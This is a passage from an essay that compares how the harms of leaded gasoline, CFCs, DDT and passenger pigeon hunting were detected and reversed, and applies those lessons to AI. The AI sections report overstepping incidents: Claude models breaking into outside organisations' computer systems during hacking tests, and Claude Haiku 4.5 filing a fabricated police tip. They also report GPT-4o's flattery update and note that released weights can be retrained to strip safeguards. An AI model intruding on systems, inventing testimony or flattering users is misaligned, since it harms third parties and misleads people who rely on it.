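States passed laws to protect the pigeon in the 1870s and 1880s. Michigan banned netting within about two miles of a nesting, but the few people it prosecuted were mostly poor trappers, and the large dealers carried on. H. B. Roney, who saw the killing at Petoskey and campaigned against it, was accused of exaggerating. In 1897, when almost no birds were left, a Michigan legislator proposed a ten-year ban on hunting them. Congress passed the first federal wildlife protection law, the Lacey Act, in 1900. It restricted shipments of illegally killed game between states, which a single state could not control,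 but it came too late to save the pigeon.

The decline was noticeable by the 1870s, more than 20 years after the railway trade began, but no effective control arrived while there were still birds to save.

### Hunting or the loss of forest

Some biologists doubt that hunters alone could have wiped out the species, because professional hunting should have eased as colonies became harder to find. They point instead to deforestation, since the pigeons depended on the nuts of mature trees and farmers cleared about 180 million acres of forest between 1850 and 1910.

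*Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon* (Stanton, 2014) is the most careful attempt to separate the two causes. Stanton built 6,000 versions of a population model, each with different assumptions about breeding, hunting, forest loss and failed nestings, and ran each one 1,000 times. She estimated that forest clearing cut suitable breeding habitat by about 53 percent during the 19th century.

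In the model, forest loss shrank the population considerably and lowered its typical minimum more than hunting did, but it almost never led to extinction. The population fell to 1,000 females, which Stanton treated as extinction in practice, in only 467 of the 6,000 versions, all of which included commercial hunting. Within that group, the size of the harvest mattered most, followed by how fast the birds could breed and how often their colonies failed, while forest loss had almost no influence.

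This is good evidence that hunting was the main cause. That explanation also fits the location of the last great nestings, which were in the northern woods, where a lot of forest remained. However, harvests in the model became dangerous at about 4 million birds a year, only about 0.13% of 3 billion. A harvest that small could matter only in combination with slow breeding and frequent nest failures. Hunters caused many of those failures by driving adults off their nests, so the number of birds they shipped understates the damage they did.

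Extinction was also rare in the model, occurring in fewer than 5 percent of runs even in the 467 riskiest versions. Either the real species was unlucky or the model is missing something. The missing factor may be the Allee effect, which Stanton thought likely but left out because there were no data to estimate it.

### The Allee effect

In most simple population models, animals do better when there are fewer of them, because each one gets more food. The Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Allee, is a fall in a population's growth rate when the population becomes small or sparse. If it is strong enough, growth turns negative below some threshold. A simple equation for this is:

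yearly change = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) × (*N*/*A* − 1)

*N* is the number of birds, *K* is the number the food supply can support, *A* is the threshold, and *r* sets how fast the population changes. The first three terms on the right are the standard equation for a population with limited food. The last term adds the Allee effect. When *N* is below *A*, this term is negative and the population shrinks, even if nobody hunts.

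These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the forest can support 3 billion birds, the threshold is 1 billion, *r* is 0.24, and hunters kill 150 million birds every year.

| Birds alive | Yearly change without hunting | Yearly change with hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 billion | 0 | −150 million |
| 2.5 billion | +150 million | 0 |
| 2.0 billion | +160 million | +10 million |
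| 1.5 billion | +90 million | −60 million |
| 1.0 billion | 0 | −150 million |
| 0.5 billion | −50 million | −200 million |

The harvest looks sustainable. Starting from 3 billion, the population falls to 2.5 billion and stays there. If a bad year cuts it to 2 billion, it slowly climbs back. But hunting has raised the tipping point from 1 billion to about 1.9 billion, and no one could tell this from the stable population.

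Now suppose storms and poor nut crops leave 1.8 billion birds, and hunters keep killing 150 million a year. The population shrinks by only 12 million in the first year, less than 1 percent. After ten years there are still almost 1.6 billion birds. The population drops below 1 billion in the 17th year, and by the 23rd there are none. A complete ban on hunting would save the species in year 15 but not in year 18.

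Without the Allee effect, a fixed harvest that is too large can still wipe out a population. But a ban at any time then saves the population, as long as some birds are left to breed.

Real hunters would have caught fewer birds as the flocks shrank, although the telegraph and the birds' habit of crowding together kept catches high for longer. Stanton's range for the real commercial harvest, 2 to 10 million birds a year, is also far below 150 million. The example shows how a collapse can work but doesn't indicate where the pigeon's threshold was.

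Passenger pigeons probably needed large numbers to survive. A large colony held far more eggs and chicks than the local hawks, foxes and raccoons could eat, so most of the young survived. A colony of a few hundred pairs would have attracted predators without overwhelming them. Large flocks were also probably better at finding scattered crops of nuts. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the pigeon as a model for how small groups of tumor cells die out, describes a snowball effect in which each loss made the surviving groups more vulnerable.

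But nobody measured this in wild birds. The failure of the captive flocks is weak evidence, since those birds were inbred and may have had a poor diet. People also shot many of the last wild pigeons on sight, so hunting alone may have killed them all, even if there was no threshold. The Allee effect is probably part of the explanation, but this is less certain than many retellings suggest.

The pigeon may also be a poor guide to other species. *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds* doubts that any other bird depends on huge flocks in the same way. Some birds, such as New Zealand's kakapo, have survived at very small numbers.

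### Was the population already unstable?

Geneticists have used DNA from the toe pads of museum specimens to investigate whether the pigeon was already at risk before commercial hunting began.

Hung and colleagues sequenced DNA from three passenger pigeons and estimated an effective population size of about 330,000, meaning that the species had the genetic diversity of an idealized population of that size. Effective sizes are usually smaller than actual ones, on average by a factor of about ten, but this estimate was about 10,000 times smaller than the billions of pigeons alive in the 1800s. Periods when a population is small strongly affect its genetic diversity, so Hung and colleagues concluded that pigeon numbers had repeatedly soared and crashed. The Australian plague locust has a similar pattern, with up to 100 billion insects in an outbreak and an effective population size of about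 half a million.

Hung's team also found that the area with a suitable climate for breeding was about 60 times smaller at the height of the last ice age than today. They hypothesize that hunting in the late 1800s coincided with a natural decline, and that the birds then fell below the minimum population they needed to recover. The team also suggests that settlers had earlier caused a temporary boom by planting crops and driving out Native Americans who hunted the birds, according to *Huge population fluctuations could have preceded passenger pigeon extinction* (2014). If so, the flocks that amazed Audubon were unusually large for the species.

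Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) reject this history in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*. They analyzed four full genomes and the mitochondrial DNA of 41 birds. From the mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes inherited from the mother, they estimated an effective population size of about 13 million, stable for the previous 20,000 years.

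They explain the low diversity by natural selection, which spreads helpful mutations and removes harmful ones more effectively in a very large population. The DNA next to a helpful mutation spreads with it and replaces other versions, so diversity falls nearby. The effect reaches further along a chromosome where recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between generations, is rare.

A population crash should reduce genetic diversity throughout the genome, while selection should reduce it mainly where recombination is rare. In birds, recombination is rare in the middle of the large chromosomes, which is where Murray and colleagues found the passenger pigeon's low diversity. The pattern was largely absent in the band-tailed pigeon, a close living relative with a population about a thousand times smaller.

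Murray and colleagues have the better argument, because crashes alone do not explain that pattern. Their evidence for a stable population is weaker. Mitochondrial DNA hardly recombines, so selection could have distorted that record too, and the historical estimates are hundreds of times higher than even 13 million. The population could also have swung widely from year to year around a stable long-run average, and the acorn crop makes such swings likely.

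The disagreement affects what we can learn from the case. If Hung and colleagues are right, the species was already prone to crashes before commercial hunting. If Murray and colleagues are right, even a large population that had been stable for 20,000 years could disappear within decades of a sudden change. In both accounts, commercial hunting was necessary for the extinction.

### Would modern methods have given a warning?

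Stanton also estimated how much warning the IUCN Red List would have given. She applied its rules to each simulated population one year at a time, using only the data up to that year. The relevant rule classes a species as vulnerable if it has declined by 30 percent over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A decline of 50 percent makes it endangered, and a decline of 80 percent makes it critically endangered.

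In the model, commercial hunting began in 1845. In the runs that ended in extinction, more than 90 percent of the populations counted as threatened by 1855. On average, a population qualified as threatened 43 years before its last bird died, almost always because of its rate of decline. The rules for small populations were of little use as a warning, since they applied in only 50 of the 21,297 extinctions, and then only shortly before the last bird died.

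Forty-three years would have been enough time to act, and drastic action would not have been necessary. Most of the simulated populations survived commercial hunting. Stanton suggests that hunters could have wasted fewer birds and disturbed fewer nests at little cost to the people who profited from the trade.

The rules would also have produced many false alarms. They classed as threatened about two thirds of the populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Because survivors were far more common than extinctions, only about one in 15 of the flagged populations died out by then. Stanton's title uses the word "predicted", but the rules would only have identified a serious risk. A dealer in 1855 could have correctly pointed out that most such declines do not end in extinction.

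The test also assumes perfect population counts every year, which nobody in the 1850s could have made for a nomadic bird.

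## Speed: growth, delay and the size of the harm at discovery

Trappers supplied the cities with passenger pigeons for more than 20 years before the decline was clear, and factories made CFCs for more than 40 before anyone warned that they could damage the ozone layer. The harm done during such a delay depends partly on how fast the technology spreads. AI is spreading much faster than CFCs did, but people may also discover its harms much sooner.

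### Growth during a delay

If use of a technology doubles every *D* years and goes unchecked for *L* years, it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

because *L*/*D* is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. With use doubling every seven years, an 11-year delay multiplies it about threefold. With yearly doubling, the same delay multiplies it about 2,000-fold.

Eleven years passed between Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper and the 1985 report of the ozone hole. As a check on the growth rate, the table shows total production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, using figures from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry compilation.

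| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced (metric tons) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 63,775 | |
| 1960 | 149,142 | 2.3 |
| 1967 | 402,519 | 2.7 |
| 1974 | 812,522 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 638,251 | 0.8 |
| 1988 | 796,988 | 1.2 |

A doubling time of seven years is therefore about right for the period just before the warning, and a little too long for the years before that. But the threefold rise after 1974 never happened. Production in 1985 was 13 percent below its 1974 level, largely because consumers and then several governments had turned against CFC spray cans in response to the warning, even though it was disputed.

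The formula works better for the 11 years before the warning, when production grew 3.4-fold. If someone had used Lovelock's detector to work out the threat to ozone by 1963, the warning would have come when production was less than a third of its 1974 level.

Growth also has limits. Most American gasoline already contained TEL by the mid-1930s, so the share could not double again, and any large increase in TEL use had to come from people driving more. American use of DDT had fallen far below its peak well before the 1972 decision.

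### Why the stock keeps rising

For a stock pollutant, the harm depends on how much has built up, which can go on increasing after emissions level off. A simple equation describes this:

d*S*/d*t* = *E* − *S*/*T*

*S* is the stock in the air, *E* is the amount emitted each year, and *T* is the atmospheric lifetime, the average number of years the substance stays there. The left side is the rate at which the stock changes. The lifetime is roughly 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12, so natural processes remove only about 2 percent of the CFC-11 and 1 percent of the CFC-12 each year.

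If emissions stay constant, the stock rises until removal equals emissions, at *S* = *E* × *T*. With a lifetime of 100 years, the stock closes only about 63 percent of the gap to that level in the first century.

Measurements show the early part of this rise. Between 1977 and 1984, production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was roughly flat, but their concentrations climbed steadily, by about 9 and 17 parts per trillion a year respectively, according to *Global and hemispheric means of CFC-11 and CFC-12*. A committee of UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, estimated in about 1979 that the damage would also grow under constant releases, eventually destroying around 15 percent of the ozone.

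The equation also gives a rough estimate of the cut needed. AFEAS's figures add up to about 9.4 million tons of CFC-12 produced through 1987. Even if all of it had still been in the air, natural processes would have removed only about 94,000 tons a year, while factories were making about 425,000. If production is a fair guide to emissions, emissions had to fall by at least 78 percent just to stop the stock from growing, far more than the original Montreal Protocol required.

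By 2000 production of CFC-12 was 94 percent below its 1987 level, but its concentration in the atmosphere stayed high. Even with no emissions, that concentration would take about 70 years to halve. Emissions also continue after production ends, because much of the gas is sealed inside products. *Production and Atmospheric Release* shows that by 1937 companies had made about 7,500 tons of CFC-12, and roughly three quarters of it had not yet escaped. AFEAS later estimated that insulating foam loses 3.66 percent of its remaining CFC-11 each year. At that rate half of the gas is still in the foam after 19 years.

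A delay can do a lot of damage even after use has stopped growing. Annual production of CFC-12 never again reached its 1974 level, but about 61 percent of the CFC-12 made through 2000 was made after 1974.

### How long each case took

The table gives approximate dates for the four cases.

| Case | First use | First serious warning | Strong evidence | Effective control | Detection lag | Response lag |
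|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | 1986 | 56 years | 7 years |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 | 57 years | 9 years |
| DDT (US) | 1940s | 1945 | 1967 | 1972 | 20 years | 5 years |
| Passenger pigeon | About 1850 | 1856 | 1870s | None in time | Over 20 years | No control in time |

The detection lag is counted from first use, except for DDT, where it is counted from about 1947, when eggshells began to thin. Counting from first use probably overstates the lag for CFCs, since the first few tons did almost no damage.

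Several of these dates are debatable. For leaded gasoline, 1986 marks the tightest American limit, and counting to the 1996 ban would add ten years to the response lag. For CFCs, ACHR News' *The Mysterious Increase In CFC-11 Emissions Has Scientists Baffled* dates the proof of harm to 1987. Developed countries ended almost all production on January 1, 1996, according to NOAA's *Climate Monitoring and Diagnostics Laboratory Summary Report No. 24*, but CFC-11 production elsewhere was not due to end until 2010.

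In all three chemical cases the detection lag looks much longer than the response lag, but only because the table starts counting the response lag at strong evidence. The response lag for leaded gasoline was more than 60 years if counted from Mansfield Clark's letter of 1922, and the lag for CFCs was 22 years if counted from Molina and Rowland's paper.

The total time from first use to control hardly depends on which standard of evidence a historian prefers. It was 63 years for leaded gasoline and 66 for CFCs. The total also matters for the growth formula, because use can grow during either lag.

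### How fast people are taking up AI

The best public figures on AI adoption are for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). The number of users doubled three times in about two years, or about once every eight months.

Growth has since slowed. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced in August that it had passed 1 billion. CTV News reports that the company had expected to reach that number earlier in the year but faced more competition. On September 29 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). At the average growth rate since October 2025, the number of weekly users would double about every 20 months.

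This is still about four times as fast as CFC production was growing before 1974, but it cannot last, because after three more doublings there would be more users than people alive.

AI use can keep growing for longer than the number of users. In October 2025 software developers were sending about 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute through OpenAI's systems, according to OpenAI (2025). By the time ChatGPT had 900 million users, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The number of users had grown by an eighth, while this traffic had grown 2.5-fold. This suggests that a count of users understates how fast AI use is growing, especially now that programs can run AI models all day with nobody typing. The two figures cover different customers, though, so they do not show that the average person used ChatGPT more.

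### Growth in what AI can do

CFC-12 was the same molecule in 1987 as in 1930, so the results of experiments on it never went out of date. AI models change every few months, so by the time a harm is detected, the evidence may describe a model that few people still use.

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human programmer would need for them. GPT-4 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For the years since 2023, METR currently estimates a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*, 2026).

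Over a one-year delay, the length of the tasks would grow about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about sevenfold if it doubled every 129 days. But the recent measurements are very noisy. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few tasks hard enough to show the limit of its abilities. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

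Other measures also point to a speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, which by then was doing much of the company's research.

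The cause is harder for outsiders to check than the scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

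These growth figures are good evidence that models will be considerably different after a delay of even a year, but putting them into the growth formula would not give the size of a future harm. Each ton of CFC-12 does about as much damage as the next, whereas nobody knows how harm varies with the length of task a model can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no true scale like the degrees used for temperature, so even "twice as capable" has no clear meaning.

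### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than it seems to. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and their adoption by people and organizations. Methods can improve quickly, but the later steps take decades because companies have to reorganize their work and learn where the technology fails. If the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, society will have time to adapt.

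Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

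They think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but didn't help with a new patient. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further limits.

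The number of ChatGPT users is only a partial measure of AI's growth. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to a tool from relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and use has grown a great deal since, but the distinction is still useful.

Some users, including AI developers, adopt AI almost immediately. Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Hospitals may take 20 years to reorganize around AI, but that does not slow the companies building the next model or restrain criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval.

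Recent incidents also count against the idea that the risks come mainly from deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real computer systems of outside organizations. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, so they did not depend on customers adopting the models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup connected them to the internet.

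The historical cases show that slow adoption offers little protection if detection is even slower. CFC production took five or six years to double on average between 1950 and 1974, which is slow compared with ChatGPT's growth, yet the gases damaged the ozone layer worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that hospitals and most offices will adopt AI slowly, but their case for safety also depends on people noticing harms early.

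### Finding harm faster

We have some reason to expect that people will. Nobody kept a record of where each gram of lead went, but AI developers can store what their models do and search it later. Infobae reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Its monitoring systems blocked about one decision in 47,000 in real time, and a later review flagged one or two in every thousand.

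A false police tip in the summer of 2026 is a small test case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

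Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. It stopped the automated testing as soon as it found out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The detection lag was about ten weeks and the response lag was close to zero, which is much faster than the 56 years for leaded gasoline. At METR's current estimate of the growth rate, the length of tasks that models can do would have grown by about half in those ten weeks.

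The police were more critical and called the delay "unacceptable", though they had not noticed the tip themselves. The website had marked it as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached a detective. If it had, the police might have spent those ten weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair.

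Some of the break-ins went unnoticed for longer. According to Anthropic's first account, the company began reviewing its records on July 23, 2026, and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. But its search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the relevant transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

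The detection lag for the January incident was therefore about seven months. Task length, doubling every 129 days, would triple in that time. CFC production, doubling every seven years, would have taken 11 years to triple.

These lags are short partly because a developer was searching its own records and chose to publish what it found, and neither is guaranteed. A developer has no transcripts to search when someone downloads a model and runs it on a private computer. Searching can find a false tip or a break-in because a reader can recognize either one in a single transcript, but it would probably miss a harm like the small loss of IQ from lead, which can't be recognized from a single case.

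## Reversal: what made the harms hard to undo

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found the break-ins, which was enough to prevent more. CFCs were much harder to stop, and the gas already in the air kept destroying ozone after production ended.

A harm can be hard to undo for four main reasons. The substance may persist long after people stop releasing it. A biological loss, such as extinction, may be permanent. The economy may have come to depend on the product (entrenchment), and the people who profit from it may resist giving it up. Persistence and biological loss limit what anyone can repair, while entrenchment and resistance mostly delay the decision to stop.

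### Scoring the four cases

These scores are rough judgments.

| Case | Persistence | Loss of something living | Entrenchment | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | High: lead never breaks down | Partial: lost IQ is permanent, but later children can escape it | High until new cars needed unleaded fuel | High: Ethyl fought for 50 years |
| CFCs | High: 50 to 100 years in the air | Low: sunlight makes new ozone | Medium: less than the industry thought | Medium: DuPont gave in after 13 years |
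| DDT | High: decades in soil | Partial: some local populations died out, but the species survived | Low on American farms by 1972, higher in malaria control | Medium: defenders fought in hearings and in court |
| Passenger pigeon | None | Total | Low: few people needed the meat | Low: about 1,200 trappers and some dealers |

The passenger pigeon scores lowest in three of the columns, yet it is the only case nobody has been able to reverse. Adding up the scores would therefore be misleading, because one absolute obstacle is enough to prevent reversal.

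A hunting ban in the 1870s would have cost very little. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the environmental law professor Edward Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that may explain why legislators did not pass one. When nobody knows how much of a fishery or similar resource people can safely take, political pressure favors optimistic estimates because they allow a larger catch. The Ohio committee that reportedly called the pigeon "wonderfully prolific" fits this argument well.

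### Substitutes and proof of harm

Researchers have paid much less attention to how societies give up a technology than to how new ones emerge, according to *Technologies in Decline*. Comparing different uses of the same chemical is useful because the proof of harm is the same for each use, so it can't explain why some ended long before others.

Because cheap replacements existed, the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when the threat to ozone was still a disputed theory. Refrigerator makers kept using CFCs for well over a decade after that. Nearly 40 years after the Montreal Protocol, airlines still carry halon 1301, a fire-suppressing gas that also destroys ozone, because they lack effective alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

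DDT was also easier to give up where there were substitutes. William Ruckelshaus canceled its use on cotton, where farmers had other insecticides, but governments still allow it on the walls of houses in places where no alternative is affordable.

Most small piston-engine planes still burn leaded gasoline, although hardly anyone now disputes that lead harms children. The EPA concluded in October 2023 that lead from these planes endangers public health. But some of the planes need high-octane fuel to avoid knock, which can make an engine fail in flight. For decades, no unleaded fuel suited all of them. The Federal Aviation Administration approved one in 2022, but few airports have sold it. The government and the industry aim to phase out leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030.

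These comparisons probably overstate the importance of substitutes somewhat. The uses that survive tend to be small or unusually valuable, and either would be a reason to exempt them whether or not substitutes exist. Substitutes also don't appear on their own. DuPont, for example, cut back its work on CFC replacements when regulation seemed unlikely. Proof of harm did matter for the complete phase-out of CFCs, which governments agreed to only after scientists had explained the ozone hole.

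A substitute is not always enough. Shooting clubs could buy clay targets from 1880, but many kept shooting live pigeons. Action against the three chemicals seems to have nearly required an acceptable substitute, but not conclusive proof of harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave a more general reason why harmful technologies are hard to withdraw. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. He summarized the first half of this problem as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?*, 2012).

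His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

CFCs fit the dilemma closely, because GM could have dropped them in 1930 at almost no cost but had no reason to. Leaded gasoline does not fit, because the need for change was foreseeable while change was still easy. In 1925 few drivers depended on it, Ethyl had suspended sales, and Yandell Henderson had already predicted how the poisoning would develop. The first warnings about DDT also came early, although nobody foresaw that it would thin birds' eggshells.

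Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies they can correct later and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he judged a decision partly by its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle.

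He also thought that competition makes a technology harder to redirect, because rivals concentrate on doing the same thing better and stop exploring alternatives. Another obstacle was that a few experts tend to dominate a field, which is known as the "Kehoe problem" after Ethyl's medical director.

Some critics think Collingridge separated technology too sharply from the society around it. He replied that a technology's history obviously includes its social and institutional side. The objection has some merit, since a technology's early and late stages often overlap. By the 1970s, for example, CFCs were entrenched in refrigerators but easy to remove from spray cans.

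### When the dilemma is mild or severe

Parson points out that people have controlled some technologies, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. He asks what makes the dilemma better or worse in practice, and looks separately at how much people know about a risk and how much power they have to control it.

The dilemma is mild when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new industrial process may be poorly understood, but chemists already know what its smoke will do. Regulators often start late, as they did with car exhaust, but the case for control gets easier to win over time because the pollution grows and engineers show that they can reduce it at moderate cost.

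It is also mild when engineers build heavy precautions into a system, as they have with nuclear power and airliners. Nobody can fully calculate the risks, but a few competent organizations run the equipment, and almost everyone agrees that an accident would be terrible. Parson cites an estimate that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people at first and will kill about 4,000 through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

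Dangerous scientific research is another mild case, because governments pay for much of it and can pause it. Scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the risk. Parson concedes that the good outcomes in such cases may have been luck.

The dilemma is severe when a harm works through a mechanism that scientists had not known about, as with smog, the buildup of DDT in animals, and CFCs. Scientists sincerely disagree about the discovery for a while, companies with money at stake join the argument, and regulators may lack the legal powers they need. Parson expects unfamiliar mechanisms of harm to predict trouble better than unfamiliar technologies do.

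A technology is also hard to control when its harm depends mostly on how people respond to it, as with smartphones, or when its name covers many different things. Parson put AI in the second group in 2016. A rule about "AI" can cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones, and developers may be able to avoid it by making small changes.

Leaded gasoline fits this scheme poorly. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, which suggests a mild case, yet control took more than 60 years. Parson counts harm from a known poison at doses people thought safe as a new mechanism, which would make lead a severe case. But in 1925 experts disagreed about the effect of those very doses. The scheme therefore seems better at explaining past cases than at sorting new technologies in advance.

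AI is hard to place for a similar reason. A few companies train the most capable models in very large data centers, an arrangement that resembles nuclear power. But people agree much less about the danger, and companies pay for most of the research themselves, so governments can't pause it by withholding grants.

### What remains today

Parson counts late control as a success only if nature is resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or permanent damage. The four cases differ greatly in this respect.

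Lead from old exhaust remains in soil in cities and along busy roads, and wind and traffic stir it back into the air. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues at Imperial College London attributed up to 40 percent of the lead in London's airborne particles to leaded gasoline, which Britain had taken off general sale at the end of 1999.

DDT persists in sediment. A Montrose Chemical factory in Los Angeles discharged DDT into the sewers until 1971, and the EPA has estimated that about 100 tons settled on the seabed nearby. California still advises people not to eat some of the fish caught there.

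The passenger pigeon is extinct, but the American nonprofit Revive & Restore has been working since 2012 on a replacement. It plans to compare DNA from museum specimens with that of the band-tailed pigeon, pick out the differences that matter most, and edit them into the cells that become eggs and sperm. The offspring of birds with those cells would carry the edits. No such bird had hatched by the end of 2025.

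Even if the project succeeds, it will produce a band-tailed pigeon with some passenger pigeon genes. The first chicks would have no adults of their own kind to learn from. Their flock would also be very small at first, and it could not survive in the wild without a lot of help if the Allee effect was as strong as many biologists suspect.

### How researchers traced the CFC-11

The unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012 shows that a ban can fail and that good monitoring can catch the failure quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) used data from two independent networks that measure the gas at remote sites around the world.

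Without new emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would fall by about 2 percent a year. Between 2014 and 2018 it fell by only 0.5 percent a year, so emissions must have been replacing roughly the other 1.5 percent. The decline should have been speeding up as old foam and refrigeration equipment had less CFC-11 left to leak, but by 2017–18 it had slowed to 0.3 percent a year.

The measurements also suggested where the gas was coming from. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so gas from a northern source builds up in the north first. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres widened after 2012. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, which pointed to eastern Asia.

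Researchers needed stations much closer to the region to find it. Matthew Rigby, who led the work, told the science magazine Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse with distance. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) reported that stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed signs of falling regional emissions, while those in eastern Asia showed a rise.

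The team then combined the readings with weather data in computer models that trace polluted air back to its source. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* names Shandong and Hebei provinces and puts the increase at about 7,000 metric tons a year.

Montzka and colleagues estimate that world emissions of CFC-11 averaged 56,000 tons a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 in 2014–2018, so eastern China accounted for about half of the increase. Nobody has located the sources of the rest. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the air measurements implied.

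Emissions fell to 52,000 tons in 2019, before the pandemic could have affected them. The detection lag was about five years and the response lag about one, both much shorter than in the original CFC case. This time, chemists knew what to look for and already had instruments running.

Some of the damage is still to come, because much of the illegally produced CFC-11 is probably still in insulating foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tons to the amount held in foam. If foam releases 3.66 percent of its CFC-11 a year, as AFEAS estimated, roughly 3,000 to 27,000 tons of that would escape in the first year.

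### Switching off AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, whereas no one could recall CFC-12 once it was in the air. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. The company began to reverse the update within days.

This does not work once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, copy it, or retrain it to drop its safeguards. The developer can take down the original file but cannot recall the copies.

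Published weights resemble a persistent chemical, but in important ways their persistence is less of a problem than that of CFCs. A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, whereas CFC-11 destroys ozone whether or not anyone wants it to. The largest models also need expensive hardware, and people lose interest in old models as better ones appear.

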